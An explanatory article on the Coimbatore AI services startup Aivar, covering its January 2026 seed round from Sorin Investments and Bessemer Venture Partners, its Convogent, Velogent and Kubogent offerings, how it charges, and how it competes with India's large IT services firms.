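# Aivar's $4.6 million seed round of January 2026

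## The funding round, the company and its investors

Aivar, a company in Coimbatore in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, builds and runs AI systems for other companies. Four former employees of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, founded it in 2024. On 8 January 2026 Aivar announced that it had raised $4.6 million from two venture capital firms, Sorin Investments of Mumbai and Bessemer Venture Partners of the United States, to expand in India, the US and the Middle East.

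Aivar's $4.6 million seed round is tiny by the standards of AI investment, and it is interesting mainly as a bet on a type of company. India's large IT services firms build, connect and run software for clients around the world, and have traditionally charged for their staff's time. Aivar is an AI-native services firm, founded to do much of its work with AI, and it wants work that would otherwise go to the big firms. Judging the bet depends partly on facts about the deal and the company, few of which are public.

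### The terms

Pathak notes in *AI services startup Aivar raises $4.6 Mn from Sorin Investments and Bessemer* that the terms come from a company press release. Sorin led the round and Bessemer took part. Inc42's *AI Startup Aivar Raises $4.6 Mn To Fuel International Expansion* gives the amount in rupees, ₹41.3 crore (a crore is ten million), and lists the planned uses: expansion in the three regions, senior hires, stronger delivery capabilities, and more of the reusable software that Aivar adapts for each client. Aivar has not said how it will divide the money among these uses.

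Entrepreneur India's *AI services firm Aivar Bags USD 4.6 Mn Funding* gives the same facts in much the same words, including the example of a logistics client. The press reports therefore have a single source, the company, and their agreement adds little. There is no doubt that the deal happened, because a Sorin partner, Mandar Dandekar, commented on it in Elets Technomedia's *Coimbatore-Based AI Startup Aivar Raises $4.6 Million in Seed Funding* (2026), and Aivar's law firm publicised its own part.

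A seed round is an early sale of new shares in a young company to outside investors, usually before a larger "Series A" round. The company spends the money and does not have to repay it. The investors profit only if someone later buys their shares at a higher price, whether another investor, an acquirer, or the public after a stock market listing. Many young companies never get that far, but venture funds accept this because a few large successes can cover the losses from many failures. A seed investment is therefore fairly weak evidence about a company's prospects, since an investor can rationally make one while thinking that the company will probably fail.

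The lead investor negotiates the price and main terms with the founders, does most of the checks on the company's accounts, contracts and legal position, and usually puts in the most money. It often takes a board seat. Other investors join on broadly the same terms, relying partly on the lead's checks. Sorin seems to like an active role. It planned to take part in key decisions at the companies it backed, according to Inc42's *Former KKR India Head Sanjay Nayar's Sorin Investments Hits Final Close*. Whether it has a seat on Aivar's board is not public.

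The law firm SKS Advisor represented Aivar in the negotiation. *SKS Advisor acts on Aivar pre-Series A fundraise*, a notice on the Indian legal news site Bar & Bench, says the firm structured the transaction, supported the investors' due diligence checks, negotiated the binding contracts, and handled the corporate paperwork through to closing.

### Seed or pre-Series A?

The title of the law firm's notice calls the deal a "pre-Series A" round, while the press reports call it a seed round. The amount and the investors are the same, so both terms refer to the same deal.

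No regulator or register defines labels such as "seed" and "Series A". They reflect the usual order in which a company raises a seed round, then a Series A, then a Series B, typically for larger sums each time. "Pre-Series A" is a later term for money raised between the first two. Companies choose their own labels, and they have some reason to call a round "seed" because that keeps "Series A" free for a bigger round later. Either "seed" or "pre-Series A" would fit Aivar's round. The company had taken no outside capital before, which suits "seed", but it already had dozens of customers, while many startups have none when they raise seed money.

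The label on a funding round is a poor guide to its size. Sorin also invested in The Pant Project, a brand that sells custom-made trousers, in June 2024. That round came to about $4.25 million, and VCCircle's *Sorin Investments-backed The Pant Project raises Series B round* (2026) calls it a Series A. Aivar's seed round, nineteen months later, was larger.

### What the parties did not disclose

VCCircle's report on the trouser company also gives a valuation, which the coverage of Aivar does not. The Pant Project raised ₹35.5 crore at a valuation of around ₹155 crore. The investors bought about 23% of the company if that valuation included the new money, or about 19% if it did not.

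The reports give neither Aivar's valuation nor the stake sold, so neither can be calculated. A company's value after a round equals the money raised divided by the fraction sold. If $4.6 million bought 10% of Aivar, the investors valued it at $46 million. If it bought 25%, they valued it at $18.4 million. Neither figure would be very surprising for a round like this. At the lower valuation, the investors could do well if Aivar became a decent mid-sized consultancy, but at the higher one they need it to become considerably larger.

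The reports also leave out revenue, profit and the amount each investor put in. Missing revenue is probably the worst gap, because with that figure an outsider could work out what the average customer pays, and so whether Aivar's clients are buying large systems or small experiments.

Some of this may be in official filings. Indian private companies have to file annual accounts and notices of new share issues with the Registrar of Companies, and a job advert, ScoutJobs' *Associate Cloud Architect at Aivar Innovations Private Limited*, gives the name of the Indian company to search for. The coverage does not name the entity that issued the shares, and if it was a foreign parent company, the Indian filings would reveal less.

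### The company

The four founders are Kousik Rajendran, Praveen Jayakumar, Ashwin Ram Ravichandran and Aadharsh Ayappan. Inc42 describes them as former AWS executives, and Elets Technomedia describes them as former AWS colleagues. Neither gives the job titles that would show how senior they were.

Aivar's founders have stayed close to AWS, their old employer. The company advertises "AWS validation", presumably a reference to the partner programmes in which AWS vets firms that build on its systems. It also sells through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online catalogue of other firms' software and services, offering to build AI systems inside the client's own AWS environment. The connection may well help explain how a new firm in Coimbatore found so many customers so fast, though Aivar has not said how many of them came through AWS.

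The company says it employs more than 100 people and grew without outside capital until this round. This suggests that clients were paying it substantial fees, which is not true of every AI startup at this stage. Growing without investment is easier for a services firm, however, because it can bill its first client within weeks and pay its staff out of the fees. A company developing a software product may spend years paying engineers before it has anything to sell.

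The headline figure is more than 80 customers. It too comes from Aivar, and it is hard to interpret.

Pathak reports that Aivar reached this number of customers "in under a year of operations", but a company founded in 2024 was more than a year old on 8 January 2026. Either Aivar began trading some time after it was founded, or the phrase was out of date when the press release went out. Neither explanation implies dishonesty. If the claim is accurate, Aivar signed up an average of about seven new customers a month.

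A bigger difficulty is what counts as a customer. Pathak says Aivar "has grown to" more than 80 customers, which could include everyone who ever signed a contract. Inc42 says Aivar "claims to be working with" more than 80, which would mean active customers. The staff numbers make the second reading doubtful. A hundred people across 80 active clients is 1.25 people per client, before subtracting those who work in sales, finance or management, or on Aivar's own software. If a typical project needed four people, Aivar could run at most 25 at once.

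Several things could reconcile these numbers. Projects may be short. The logistics client in the press release had its initial deployment within six to eight weeks, and at that pace one team could serve several clients in a year. Finished systems that Aivar only maintains might need just a few hours of work a week. Some engagements are also probably very small. According to the AWS Marketplace listing, customers typically start with an "AI Readiness and Strategy Assessment", which is consulting done before anything is built. Most companies would count a client that bought only the assessment as a customer.

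Aivar has probably been paid for something by 80 organisations in total, and the number with a working system that it built or runs is probably lower, perhaps much lower. Eighty is still a respectable total for a young firm, but it is poor evidence that Aivar already does the kind of work that large IT services firms do, where one client can occupy hundreds of people for years.

### Sorin Investments

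Sanjay Nayar, who used to run the Indian business of the American private equity firm KKR, founded Sorin with Angad Banga of the Caravel Group, a family company in Hong Kong. The firm had raised $100 million for its first fund by 2022 and announced the final total of ₹1,350 crore (then about $160 million) in May 2024. In *Sorin Investments Announces INR 1,350 Cr Early-Stage Maiden Fund Closure*, Gupta (2024) lists the main backers from Sorin's official release. They include the founders' families, the KKR co-founder Henry Kravis and other senior KKR partners, the Munjal family, and the Indian state development bank SIDBI.

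Aivar's seed round is an unusually early investment for Sorin, judging by the firm's stated plans. When Sorin began raising the fund, it planned about a dozen investments of $2 million to $10 million each, in companies at Series A to Series C, as Inc42 reported in *Sanjay Nayar's Sorin Investments Raises $100 Mn In First Close*. By 2024 its stated focus was Series A and B. The size of Aivar's round does fit the original range, which gives some support to the lawyers' "pre-Series A" label. Sorin may have regarded Aivar as a company close to its usual stage that had not raised money before.

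Sorin has made other AI investments of roughly this size. It led a $7 million Series A in Beacon.li, which makes AI assistants for users of business software, according to Inc42's *AI Startup Beacon.li Bags $7 Mn Led By Sanjay Nayar's Sorin Investments*. In August 2026, it led a ₹30 crore ($3.1 million) round in Kily, whose AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks, calling other software as they go) work for consumer brands on shopping platforms, as Entrepreneur India reported in *AI Startup Kily Bags INR 30 Cr in Sorin Investments-led Round* (2026). Unlike Aivar, which sells projects, both companies sell a software product.

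### Bessemer Venture Partners

Bessemer is a far larger firm. It managed $18 billion worldwide in March 2025, according to *Swiggy-backer Bessemer Venture Partners raises $350m for second India fund*, a Reuters story published by DealStreetAsia. It has invested in Indian startups since 2006 and has backed more than 80 of them, including the food delivery company Swiggy, according to VCCircle's *Bessemer Venture Partners hires former Elevation Capital exec as partner* (2026). In 2021 it raised its first fund dedicated to India, worth $220 million.

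The second India fund, of $350 million, followed in March 2025, and Bessemer planned to start investing it from the middle of that year. The timing and Aivar's business both suggest that the Aivar money came from this fund. Bessemer Venture Partners' *$350 million for our next India fund* (2025) lists "AI-enabled services" first among the areas the fund would back. Early deals are normal for Bessemer in India, where more than 80% of its investments over the previous five years had been at Series A or earlier.

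The two firms' usual investment sizes allow a rough guess at how they split the round. Sorin normally invests at least $2 million. Bessemer's India team typically puts $3 million to $6 million into pre-seed and seed deals, according to AI Spectrum India's *Bessemer Venture Partners ramps up investments in Indian AI-first startups*, which is a thin source. These minimums total $5 million, more than the whole round, so if both ranges are right, at least one firm invested less than usual. Lead investors usually contribute the most, so that firm was probably Bessemer. If Sorin supplied more than half, Bessemer's share was under $2.3 million, or less than 0.7% of its second India fund. Sorin's share would then have been between 1.5% and 3% of its first fund, if the money came from that fund.

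Aivar is a small investment for both firms, and a very small one for Bessemer. A fund of that size can make such a small investment partly to look closely at a new kind of business, with the option of investing more later.

Aivar appears to have announced no further round by early December 2026. Eleven months is not a long gap between rounds; The Pant Project went 28 months between its Series A and its Series B. Bessemer Venture Partners' August 2026 essay *The rise of vertical AI-native services in India* describes Aivar as an example of a firm that reuses its earlier work for new clients, but gives no newer figures for its customers, staff or revenue.

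## What Aivar sells and how a project runs

Aivar runs its projects much as other consultancies do. It helps a client choose a use for AI, designs and builds a system, hands it over, and can then keep running it for a fee. It hopes to do this faster than its rivals by using its reusable software, which it calls accelerators. The three main ones are Convogent for conversations, Velogent for paperwork and Kubogent for the underlying infrastructure.

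### From assessment to handover

A manufacturer that hires trucking companies and employs a roomful of people to check their invoices would probably start by buying an assessment from Aivar. According to Aivar's AWS Marketplace listing, *Aivar AI Readiness and Strategy Assessment on AWS*, consultants rank the possible uses of AI by business impact and technical feasibility, and examine the client's data, security and AWS set-up. They then produce a phased plan and an estimate of the AWS costs. The manufacturer doesn't have to hire Aivar for further work.

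Suppose invoice checking ranks first. The consultants then map how staff currently do the job, design an agent to do it, and decide which of the client's systems the agent must connect to. They should also agree with the client on what would count as success. This step is easy to neglect, but without a record of how long the job took and how many mistakes staff made, nobody can tell later how much the agent improved the work.

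Aivar says building takes six to twelve weeks. Kousik Rajendran, the co-founder who runs the company, estimates that the AI model usually accounts for only about 20% of the work, and that the rest goes on things like data, integration, security and monitoring. Koteyan (2026) reports in *Why Enterprise AI Keeps Failing at the Finish Line* that Rajendran spent nearly five years at AWS as a principal solutions architect for healthcare and life sciences. That job involved helping customers design systems on AWS, which is fairly close to what Aivar now sells.

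Some of Aivar's engineers spend much of their time at clients' sites, according to Aivar Innovations' job advert *Forward Deployed Engineer*. A delivery manager runs the engagement from start to finish. In the undated advert for that job, Aivar Innovations' *Delivery Manager*, the company claims 150 staff and more than 100 enterprise customers. Both numbers are higher than in the January announcement, but they still amount to fewer than two employees per customer.

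Before a voice or chat system goes live, Aivar tests it on real conversations and gives the client the transcripts and a performance review, according to AWS Marketplace's *Convogent AI*. An invoice agent could be tested in a similar way, working alongside staff without being able to make payments. The finished system runs in the client's AWS account. Aivar supplies documentation, trains the client's administrators and provides "warranty support" for an unstated period.

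The client can then run the system itself or buy managed services, which include round-the-clock monitoring and maintenance, according to G2's *Aivar Innovations*, a promotional profile. The system needs maintenance because model providers retire old models and suppliers change the layout of their invoices. Aivar has a mild conflict of interest, since a thorough handover makes the client less likely to need it afterwards.

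### How Aivar charges

Aivar doesn't publish prices. All its AWS Marketplace listings offer "custom pricing", and a buyer has to request a private offer (a quote for that buyer alone). The listings give some idea of what each quote would cover.

| Stage | What the client gets | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Ranked uses, a plan and an AWS cost estimate | Custom quote for a time-limited engagement |
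| Design and build | A working system in the client's AWS account | Custom quote for a defined scope, with milestones |
| Handover | Documentation, training and warranty support | Apparently part of the build quote |
| Managed services | Monitoring and maintenance | Continuing fee, at rates that Aivar does not publish |

The client also pays for the computing and AI models the system uses. Since everything runs in the client's own account, that bill presumably comes from AWS. It could be substantial for a busy voice agent.

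It is unclear whether Aivar charges a fixed price or bills for its engineers' time. Under a fixed price, Aivar keeps the savings if it finishes early and bears the cost if it finishes late. If it bills by the day, working faster reduces its revenue. Phrases in the listings such as "time-boxed" and "scoped professional service" suggest fixed prices, but a firm can also bill by the day for a project with a defined scope.

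### Convogent

A voice agent is typically a chain of programs. One turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program turns the reply into speech. The model may also need to look something up or change a booking. All of this has to finish within about a second, or the caller will start talking again.

Convogent applies this to phone calls and also handles written chat. Aivar offers it in more than 100 languages and says it can switch language and topic mid-conversation. A caller might ask about a bill in Tamil, then ask in English to move an appointment. The agent has to detect the change of language, answer in a suitable voice, and bring in the rules and software for appointments while keeping track of who the caller is. An old-fashioned phone menu cannot do this, because each topic is a separate branch and the caller has to go back to the start to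 change topics.

Convogent can also route requests among model providers. It runs on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that makes this fairly easy by offering several companies' models through one interface. A router might send a question about opening hours to a small, cheap model and one about a disputed bill to a stronger model, or change provider during an outage. Routing requires extra testing, however, because two models given the same instructions will not behave identically. Aivar has not published how Convogent chooses between models.

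When the agent cannot handle a call, it passes the call and the conversation so far to a person. Aivar's suggested uses include appointment reminders, customer support and chasing late payments. Rajendran told Koteyan that it is a mistake to see voice AI as a replacement for human agents, and that the real opportunity is to help people like nurses and field technicians work faster. But the uses in the listing are mostly call-centre work, and I expect many clients to buy Convogent to employ fewer call-centre staff.

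The only hint of scale is in another job advert, Aivar Innovations' *Conversational AI Engineer*, which mentions agents that handle thousands of live conversations a day. If one person can take 60 calls a day, 3,000 calls a day would take 50 people. The advert doesn't make clear whether Aivar's agents already work at this scale or the new engineer is supposed to get them there.

### Velogent and the three-way match

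Velogent is for processes that involve many documents and rules, such as handling invoices or requests for quotations. Aivar says its agents work in the sequence "Reason, Validate, Act". One task it advertises is three-way matching, in which a company compares three records before paying a supplier. These are usually the purchase order, the invoice and a receipt showing that the goods arrived. In the invented example below, the manufacturer's contract with a trucking company replaces the receipt.

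| | Contract | Purchase order | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Not fixed | 1,000 km | 1,040 km |
| Rate per km | ₹50 | ₹50 | ₹52 |
| Total | Not fixed | ₹50,000 | ₹54,080 |

**Reason.** A language model reads the three documents, matches them to one another, and extracts the supplier's name, the order number, the distance, the rate and the total. The rate can be hard to establish because it may be in an annex to the contract, or a later amendment may have raised it when diesel became more expensive.

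**Validate.** The system then compares the numbers. Ordinary code is the sensible tool for this part, since it gives the same answer every time.

- The invoice adds up: 1,040 × ₹52 = ₹54,080. Pass.
- The rate is ₹52, and the contract allows ₹50. Fail.
- The distance is 1,040 km, and the order covers 1,000 km. Fail.
- The total is ₹4,080 more than the order. Fail.

The higher rate adds ₹2,080 to the bill (₹2 on each of 1,040 km), and the extra 40 km adds ₹2,000 at the contract rate. Many companies ignore small differences, but the rate and the distance are each 4% too high, so this invoice would fail a check with a 2% tolerance.

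**Act.** The agent then follows the client's rules. It might release the ₹50,000 that the order covers and hold the remaining ₹4,080, or it might hold the whole invoice until the trucking company sends a corrected one. Either way, it sends the case and an explanation to an employee. If the driver did have to take a longer route, the employee might approve the extra 40 km at ₹50 per km and refuse the other ₹2,080.

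But the contract and the order show only what the two companies agreed. They don't prove that the truck made the trip, so a careful client would want a delivery record before paying even the ₹50,000.

The log should contain the version of each document, the values the model extracted, the result of every check, the amounts paid and held, and the name of whoever approved the exception. An auditor could then reconstruct the decision months later. In Koteyan's article, Rajendran similarly argues that agents need audit trails and must know when to ask for human input.

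The checks catch some of the model's mistakes but not others. If the model misreads ₹52 as ₹50, the invoice no longer adds up (1,040 × ₹50 is ₹52,000) and the first check fails. But if it picks an out-of-date contract with a rate of ₹52, the rate check passes and the agent may overpay. More arithmetic would not catch that error, so a client should ask how often the agent chooses and reads the right documents.

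Aivar builds Velogent from standard AWS parts. Those named in AWS Marketplace's *Velogent AI Agent Implementation Services* include Bedrock for the models, Lambda for running short pieces of code, Step Functions for ordering the steps, and several databases. Other companies can buy the same parts, and some sell much the same service. In AWS Marketplace's *Searce Agentic AI Solution for Invoice Validation & Financial Automation*, Searce offers to check invoices against purchase orders and contracts, and Presidio even uses the word "accelerator" in AWS Marketplace's *Invoice Management AI Implementation and Integration Services*. AWS itself publishes a design for agents that match invoices, orders and receipts. Aivar's advantage, if it has one, is probably how quickly and reliably it can fit such a system to a client.

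### The logistics client

The best-known use of Velogent is at a company that sells software to the logistics industry. The system takes in contracts, analyses and reconciles documents, and creates records in supply chain systems, according to Elets Technomedia. Entrepreneur India reports that it also handles invoices. Aivar says the system cut manual effort by 80% and operating costs by more than 70%. Later deployments took two to three weeks, down from six to eight for the first.

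These results are impressive, but they come from Aivar, which has not named the client or disclosed the baseline, the number of documents or the error rate. Without the baseline, 80% could mean that ten people now do the work of 50, or that one employee has most of the week free. The error rate matters because an agent can easily save effort by missing mistakes that a person would have caught.

The two savings figures are also consistent only under fairly strict conditions. Assuming labour costs fell in line with effort, an 80% cut in labour could reduce the total cost by 70% only if labour made up at least 87.5% of the original cost. Counting the cost of running the AI would raise that minimum. Both figures could be right for a process that consists mostly of people reading documents, provided that Aivar left out its own fee for building the system.

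A month after the funding announcement, Koteyan gave a lower figure of 40% "cost improvements" in Aivar's early deployments. Both figures could be accurate, since 70% could be one good result and 40% more typical. For a prospective client, 40% or less is probably the safer planning assumption.

It is also unclear whether the "later" deployments were further workflows for the same client or projects for new clients. With the same client, much of the speed would come from already having the connections and permissions in place. Fast deployments for new clients would be much better evidence that the accelerator saves time.

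### Kubogent

Understanding Kubogent requires some knowledge of Kubernetes, free, open-source software that manages many containers across a group of machines, known as a cluster. Engineers often package a program in a container with the other software and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on any suitable machine. An engineer might specify four copies of an invoice-reading program, each with a certain amount of memory. Kubernetes finds machines with room for them, starts the copies and replaces any that crash. It can also add copies when the workload rises and remove them when it falls.

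This is useful for AI because the specialised chips that run large models are expensive, and an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one. Aivar offers a service on AWS Marketplace called *Kubogent AI*, which sets up clusters on Amazon EKS, the AWS version of Kubernetes, for training and running AI models. Its engineers design the cluster so that several teams can share it safely, tighten security, and add monitoring and a disaster recovery plan.

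The invented manufacturer would probably not need any of this, since Bedrock runs the models for its customers. Kubogent makes more sense for a client that wants to run its own models, though such a client can also get a lot of free help. AWS's *Scalable Model Inference and Agentic AI on Amazon EKS* provides a ready-made configuration, and NVIDIA, which makes many of the chips, has a tool that picks compatible software versions and settings for a given cluster. Aivar would mainly charge for adapting such a set-up to the client's own rules and getting it to work.

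Aivar's descriptions of Kubogent vary. In some job adverts, it calls the accelerator "AIOps", which normally means using AI to run computer systems rather than building systems to run AI. In another, it calls it "agentic orchestration", or coordinating AI agents. Kubogent may do all three, or the company may still have been deciding what it would do.

That advert was for a "founding" product manager to run all three accelerators, which suggests that nobody had held the job before. Other adverts list a fourth accelerator, Datagent, for data and analytics. On AWS Marketplace, Aivar offers each of the three as an implementation service. A customer who wants Velogent, for example, hires Aivar's consultants and gets the software as part of the project, and can't just subscribe to it. This also makes the accelerators look less like finished products than their names imply.

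### Dependence on AWS

Aivar delivers all these services on AWS. It also offers to move clients there, according to AWS Marketplace's *Aivar AWS Migration and Modernization Services*, and has advertised for an architect to move systems from Microsoft's and Google's clouds. A company that is happy with either of those clouds is therefore harder to sell to. Aivar is also unlikely to tell clients that another cloud would suit them better.

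In return, Aivar gets help with sales. In an advert for a head of partners, it describes its growth as "deeply tied" to partners, including the AWS sales teams it works with to win customers. The new hire would also develop relationships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Those relationships could also bring in clients, though the accelerators would still run on AWS.

The "AWS validation" that Aivar advertises could mean only that it has qualified for Select, the lowest of AWS's three tiers for services partners (the others are Advanced and Premier). Select requires a handful of trained staff, three launched projects and a $2,500 annual fee, and AWS calls these requirements the "minimum validation criteria". The term could also refer to a specialisation such as an AWS Competency, which requires "rigorous technical validation", according to Paris in *Say Hello to 158 New AWS Competency and MSP Partners*.

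Aivar seems to be in the middle of AWS's three partner tiers. It calls itself an "AWS Advanced Partner" in its advert for a head of partners, and lists "competency attainment" and a higher tier among the job's goals. It may therefore have had no competency at the time, although it could have had one and wanted another. Elsewhere it calls itself an "AWS Preferred Partner", which is not one of the three tiers. It has also described itself as "AWS-backed", but AWS is not among its announced investors, so this presumably refers to the partnership.

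If Aivar does hold the Advanced tier, that is some evidence of its customer numbers, because the tier requires at least 20 launched projects with total recurring revenue of $10,000 a month, presumably revenue for AWS. It would be better evidence than a press release that Aivar has put a fair number of systems into use. But 20 is well short of 80, the projects could include ordinary cloud migrations, and $10,000 a month across 20 projects averages only $500 each.

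### Who owns the software

Aivar says its clients own the intellectual property in the systems it deploys for them. It also reuses its software across clients. In its job posting *Cloud/DevOps Engineer*, Aivar seeks someone to write "repeatable" Terraform modules, scripts that automatically install all the accelerator software in a customer's AWS account. If the first client owned all that code outright, Aivar would need that client's permission to reuse it.

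Contracts usually solve this by dividing the software in two. "Background" intellectual property is what the supplier already had or develops independently, and "foreground" is what it creates for the client. The manufacturer would keep its own data and own the foreground, such as the connections to its accounting system and the instructions that encode its payment rules. Aivar would keep the accelerator and license it to the manufacturer.

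Whether this is a good deal for the client depends largely on the licence. It should be permanent, include the source code, and let the client or another contractor modify the software. It should also remain valid after the contract ends and if Aivar is sold or fails, which is a real possibility with a young company. With a weaker licence, the manufacturer could own its payment rules but be unable to run them without Aivar.

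Improvements are harder to divide. Suppose an engineer working for the manufacturer finds a better way to spot duplicate invoices. Aivar will want to use it elsewhere. Aivar Innovations' *Forward Deployed Engineer* (2026) includes "feeding field insights back into the product roadmap" in the job. The contract could let Aivar own general improvements, or let the client own them and license them to Aivar. It also needs a confidentiality clause, so that Aivar can reuse the method without revealing the manufacturer's freight rates to a competitor.

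Aivar's contracts are not public, so it is unclear which of these terms the company offers. A prospective client could ask whether it would be free to replace Aivar with another firm and have that firm maintain and change the whole system, including the accelerator.

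## Four views of who will put AI to work in companies

The manufacturer with the roomful of invoice checkers could hire a firm like Aivar to build the agent. It could also give the job to the large IT services firm that already maintains its accounting system, bring in engineers from a company that OpenAI or Anthropic helped set up, or ask its own programmers to do it. Each option has money and serious arguments behind it, though most of the people making those arguments would profit if they were right.

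### How the large Indian firms earn money

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and their Indian rivals sell their employees' time. CRN India's *Bessemer Venture Partners unveils AI roadmap to transform India's $264B IT industry* lists three pillars of the business: a vast supply of staff, low costs, and "follow-the-sun" delivery, in which a team passes its work at the end of the day to a team in another time zone.

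In an invented example, a firm bills an engineer in Chennai at $30 an hour and sells 1,500 hours of her time in a year, bringing in $45,000. If her pay and other direct costs come to $30,000, the firm's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the work) is a third. The client pays her rate because an engineer at home would cost far more. The firm can raise its margin by billing more of her hours or by putting more lower-paid juniors under each experienced engineer, but it has to hire to grow much. Revenue per employee at the incumbents has been flat for a decade, according to Bessemer Venture Partners.

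If the engineer uses AI to finish the same 1,500-hour job in 900 hours, the bill falls from $45,000 to $27,000, and the firm has to find a buyer for the other 600 hours. A fixed price would let the firm keep the saving, but probably only until the client asks for a share at renewal.

*Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), a roadmap from the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, lists automation, software platforms and payment for results as challenges to the technology services sector's old model of scale and low cost. It calls for the whole sector to become "AI-native".

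### The case for AI-native services firms

Bessemer published its own roadmap for the industry in October 2025, ten weeks before Aivar announced its funding, and was already looking for companies that fit it. Ghosh (2025) reported in *Bessemer looks for IT disruptor AI startups* that Nithin Kaimal, Bessemer's chief operating officer in India, wanted young AI startups that could disrupt IT services, and that the firm was evaluating 20 to 30 startups a week.

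The roadmap forecast that India's IT industry would grow from $264 billion a year to $400 billion by 2030, or almost 9% a year for five years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Push May Lift India's IT Industry Toward $400 Billion by 2030* starts from $283 billion instead, which lowers the required rate to about 7%. The growth would come from companies around the world adopting AI and sending more complex work to India.

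Kaimal said in CNBC-TV18's *India's IT sector poised to cross $400 billion by 2030* (2025) that AI would "reshape — not replace" traditional IT services and create openings for both small and large firms. Coverage of Aivar's seed round later cited the forecast, which one of Aivar's two investors had produced, as evidence of the size of the opportunity.

Entrepreneur India's *Bessemer Venture Partners Charts AI Roadmap for India's IT Services Future* (2025) also reports seven things that Bessemer said would decide which companies succeed: the team's ability, its "platform engagement", how quickly it delivers, its margins, its pricing, the markets it reaches and the field it concentrates on. Aivar publishes too little for an outsider to judge it on more than a few of these. The founders' AWS experience counts in favour of the team's ability, and six to twelve weeks is a respectable delivery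 time if it is typical.

By August 2026 Bessemer had become much more confident. In its updated essay it argues that large firms cannot easily change because their sales, staffing and pricing all depend on headcount. After winning a programme lasting several years, they have to win, define and staff the work again. An AI-native services firm has no such business to protect. It can sell a result, use AI to produce it with fewer people, and keep some of the savings. Bessemer also thinks the best AI engineers now prefer to work at such firms.

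Bessemer Venture Partners' *Owning the outcome* points out that a law firm sells a marked-up contract, not help with understanding one. Software companies used to sell tools because software could not do the whole job. If AI can do most of it, a small company can sell the finished work. Bessemer sorts the companies trying this by whether the customer buys a tool or a result, and whether the seller provides people along with the software.

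| | Customer buys a tool | Customer buys a result |
|---|---|---|
| **Software alone** | Copilot. Cursor's code editor suggests changes, and a programmer accepts or rejects them. | Autopilot. Kintsugi's software works out, files and pays a business's sales tax. |
| **Software and people** | Platform plus delivery. Wonderful licenses its platform, and its engineers set it up at the client. | AI-native services. Crosby, a law firm, reviews contracts with AI and lawyers, and takes professional responsibility for them. |

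Bessemer says that margins depend on how complex the work is, so autopilots don't necessarily make the most money, even though they need the fewest people. Its example is Palantir, a software company that sends engineers to its clients and still has a gross margin above 80%.

Aivar does not fit neatly into any of the four boxes. It supplies people as well as software, so it belongs in the bottom row. Most of its projects seem to end with a system that the client can run, which resembles platform plus delivery. However, the client cannot license the accelerators without hiring the consultants. A client that buys managed services gets something closer to a result, but nothing public suggests that Aivar takes responsibility for each invoice its agents approve, as Crosby does for each contract. Bessemer mentions Aivar in a passage about AI-native services, so it evidently places the company in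 the bottom right. The less flattering label "AI consultancy with some reusable software" is probably more accurate.

A larger problem is that Bessemer's August argument is mostly about specialists. Bessemer favours firms that master one difficult, regulated process, such as reporting the side effects of drugs, and build up knowledge that rivals cannot quickly copy. EvenUp, for example, prepares personal injury claims and trained its system on hundreds of thousands of cases. Aivar, by contrast, sells phone agents, document processing and computing clusters to companies in many industries. Bessemer also warns that basic customer-service chat, a market Convogent sells into, is becoming a commodity with falling prices and margins. Aivar could still specialise, and its logistics work would be an obvious place to start, but as of 2026 the best arguments for its type of company only partly apply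 to it.

Sorin gave a more general reason. Its partner Mandar Dandekar said in the announcement that Aivar stood out by combining deep cloud expertise with AI-native accelerators. Sorin published a longer explanation on 12 January 2026, according to F4 Fund's directory entry *Sorin Investments*. The entry also lists an earlier Sorin investment in Uniqus Consultech, an accounting and sustainability consultancy that later raised money at a valuation of $250 million. That investment may have made Sorin more willing than most venture firms to back a company that sells people's work. Sorin aims for stakes of at least 10%. If it got one here, Aivar was worth no more than $46 million after the round.

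Both firms own part of Aivar and profit if they are right. Bessemer also benefits because an essay about the great opportunity in AI-native services attracts founders seeking funding and helps its portfolio companies find customers. Investing money is better evidence of belief than writing an essay, and these interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check Bessemer's account of its portfolio companies' rivals.

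### The case for the large IT services firms

Much of the case for the large IT services firms rests on their knowledge of clients' systems, the trust of the people who sign the contracts, and enough staff to change a whole department at once. A bank's loan system, for example, may be 30 years old, with undocumented rules and a nightly file that fails whenever a holiday falls on a Monday. A firm that has maintained the system for the last 15 years knows this, while a new firm with an excellent AI agent would have to find out and might break something in the process.

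Fortune (2026) described a 26-year-old employee whose productivity AI tools had multiplied fivefold, and asked what it would take to do the same across a large bank's lending, with thousands of underwriters, risk analysts and compliance staff. It concluded that no single employee or off-the-shelf tool could do it. Someone would have to redesign the work, connect the systems, retrain the staff and satisfy the regulators. A firm with 100 people would also struggle to do this.

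Large clients still buy such work. Accenture, which is based in Ireland but competes with the Indian firms, almost doubled its bookings for generative AI to $5.9 billion in its 2025 financial year. It also took over much of the data and AI work of Telstra, Australia's largest telecoms company, which cut its suppliers for this work from 18 to two. A client cutting suppliers in this way is not looking for a startup such as Aivar. The Accenture and Telstra examples both come from Bessemer's August essay, although they count against Bessemer's position.

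*The "Death" Of IT Services Is Greatly Exaggerated*, by the research firm Forrester, argues that AI lowers the cost of each piece of technology work, but expects total demand to rise because companies will order much more work, and more complicated work. It says the same happened when work moved offshore and when companies moved their systems to the cloud.

This is possible, but the increase has to be large. If AI cuts the price of a typical job by 40%, clients must order two-thirds more work to keep the industry's revenue level. With a 60% cut, they must order two and a half times as much. Plenty of companies have long lists of software projects they could never afford, so demand could grow that much in some areas. That is less likely in areas like routine maintenance, where a company has a limited number of systems to maintain.

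Even if Forrester is right about demand, TCS and Infosys may not get the work. Forrester expects the gains to go to firms that build their own AI platforms, know their clients' industries and charge for results, and Aivar could argue that it fits this description well.

Recent results do little to support the case for the large firms. According to Bessemer, revenue at India's five largest IT services companies grew by an average of 1.2% in the year to March 2026, excluding currency effects. Bessemer also says that in May 2026 the Nifty IT index of ten large Indian IT companies was 39% below its December 2024 peak.

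Bessemer has an interest in making its portfolio companies' rivals look weak, but the management consultancy Bain & Company describes the global sector similarly. It reports that growth has slowed to about 2% to 3% a year, from 4% to 5% before Covid-19, and that margins have fallen by more than two percentage points. Bain also has an interest, since it has invested in OpenAI's services company, but it says AI is not the only force reshaping the sector.

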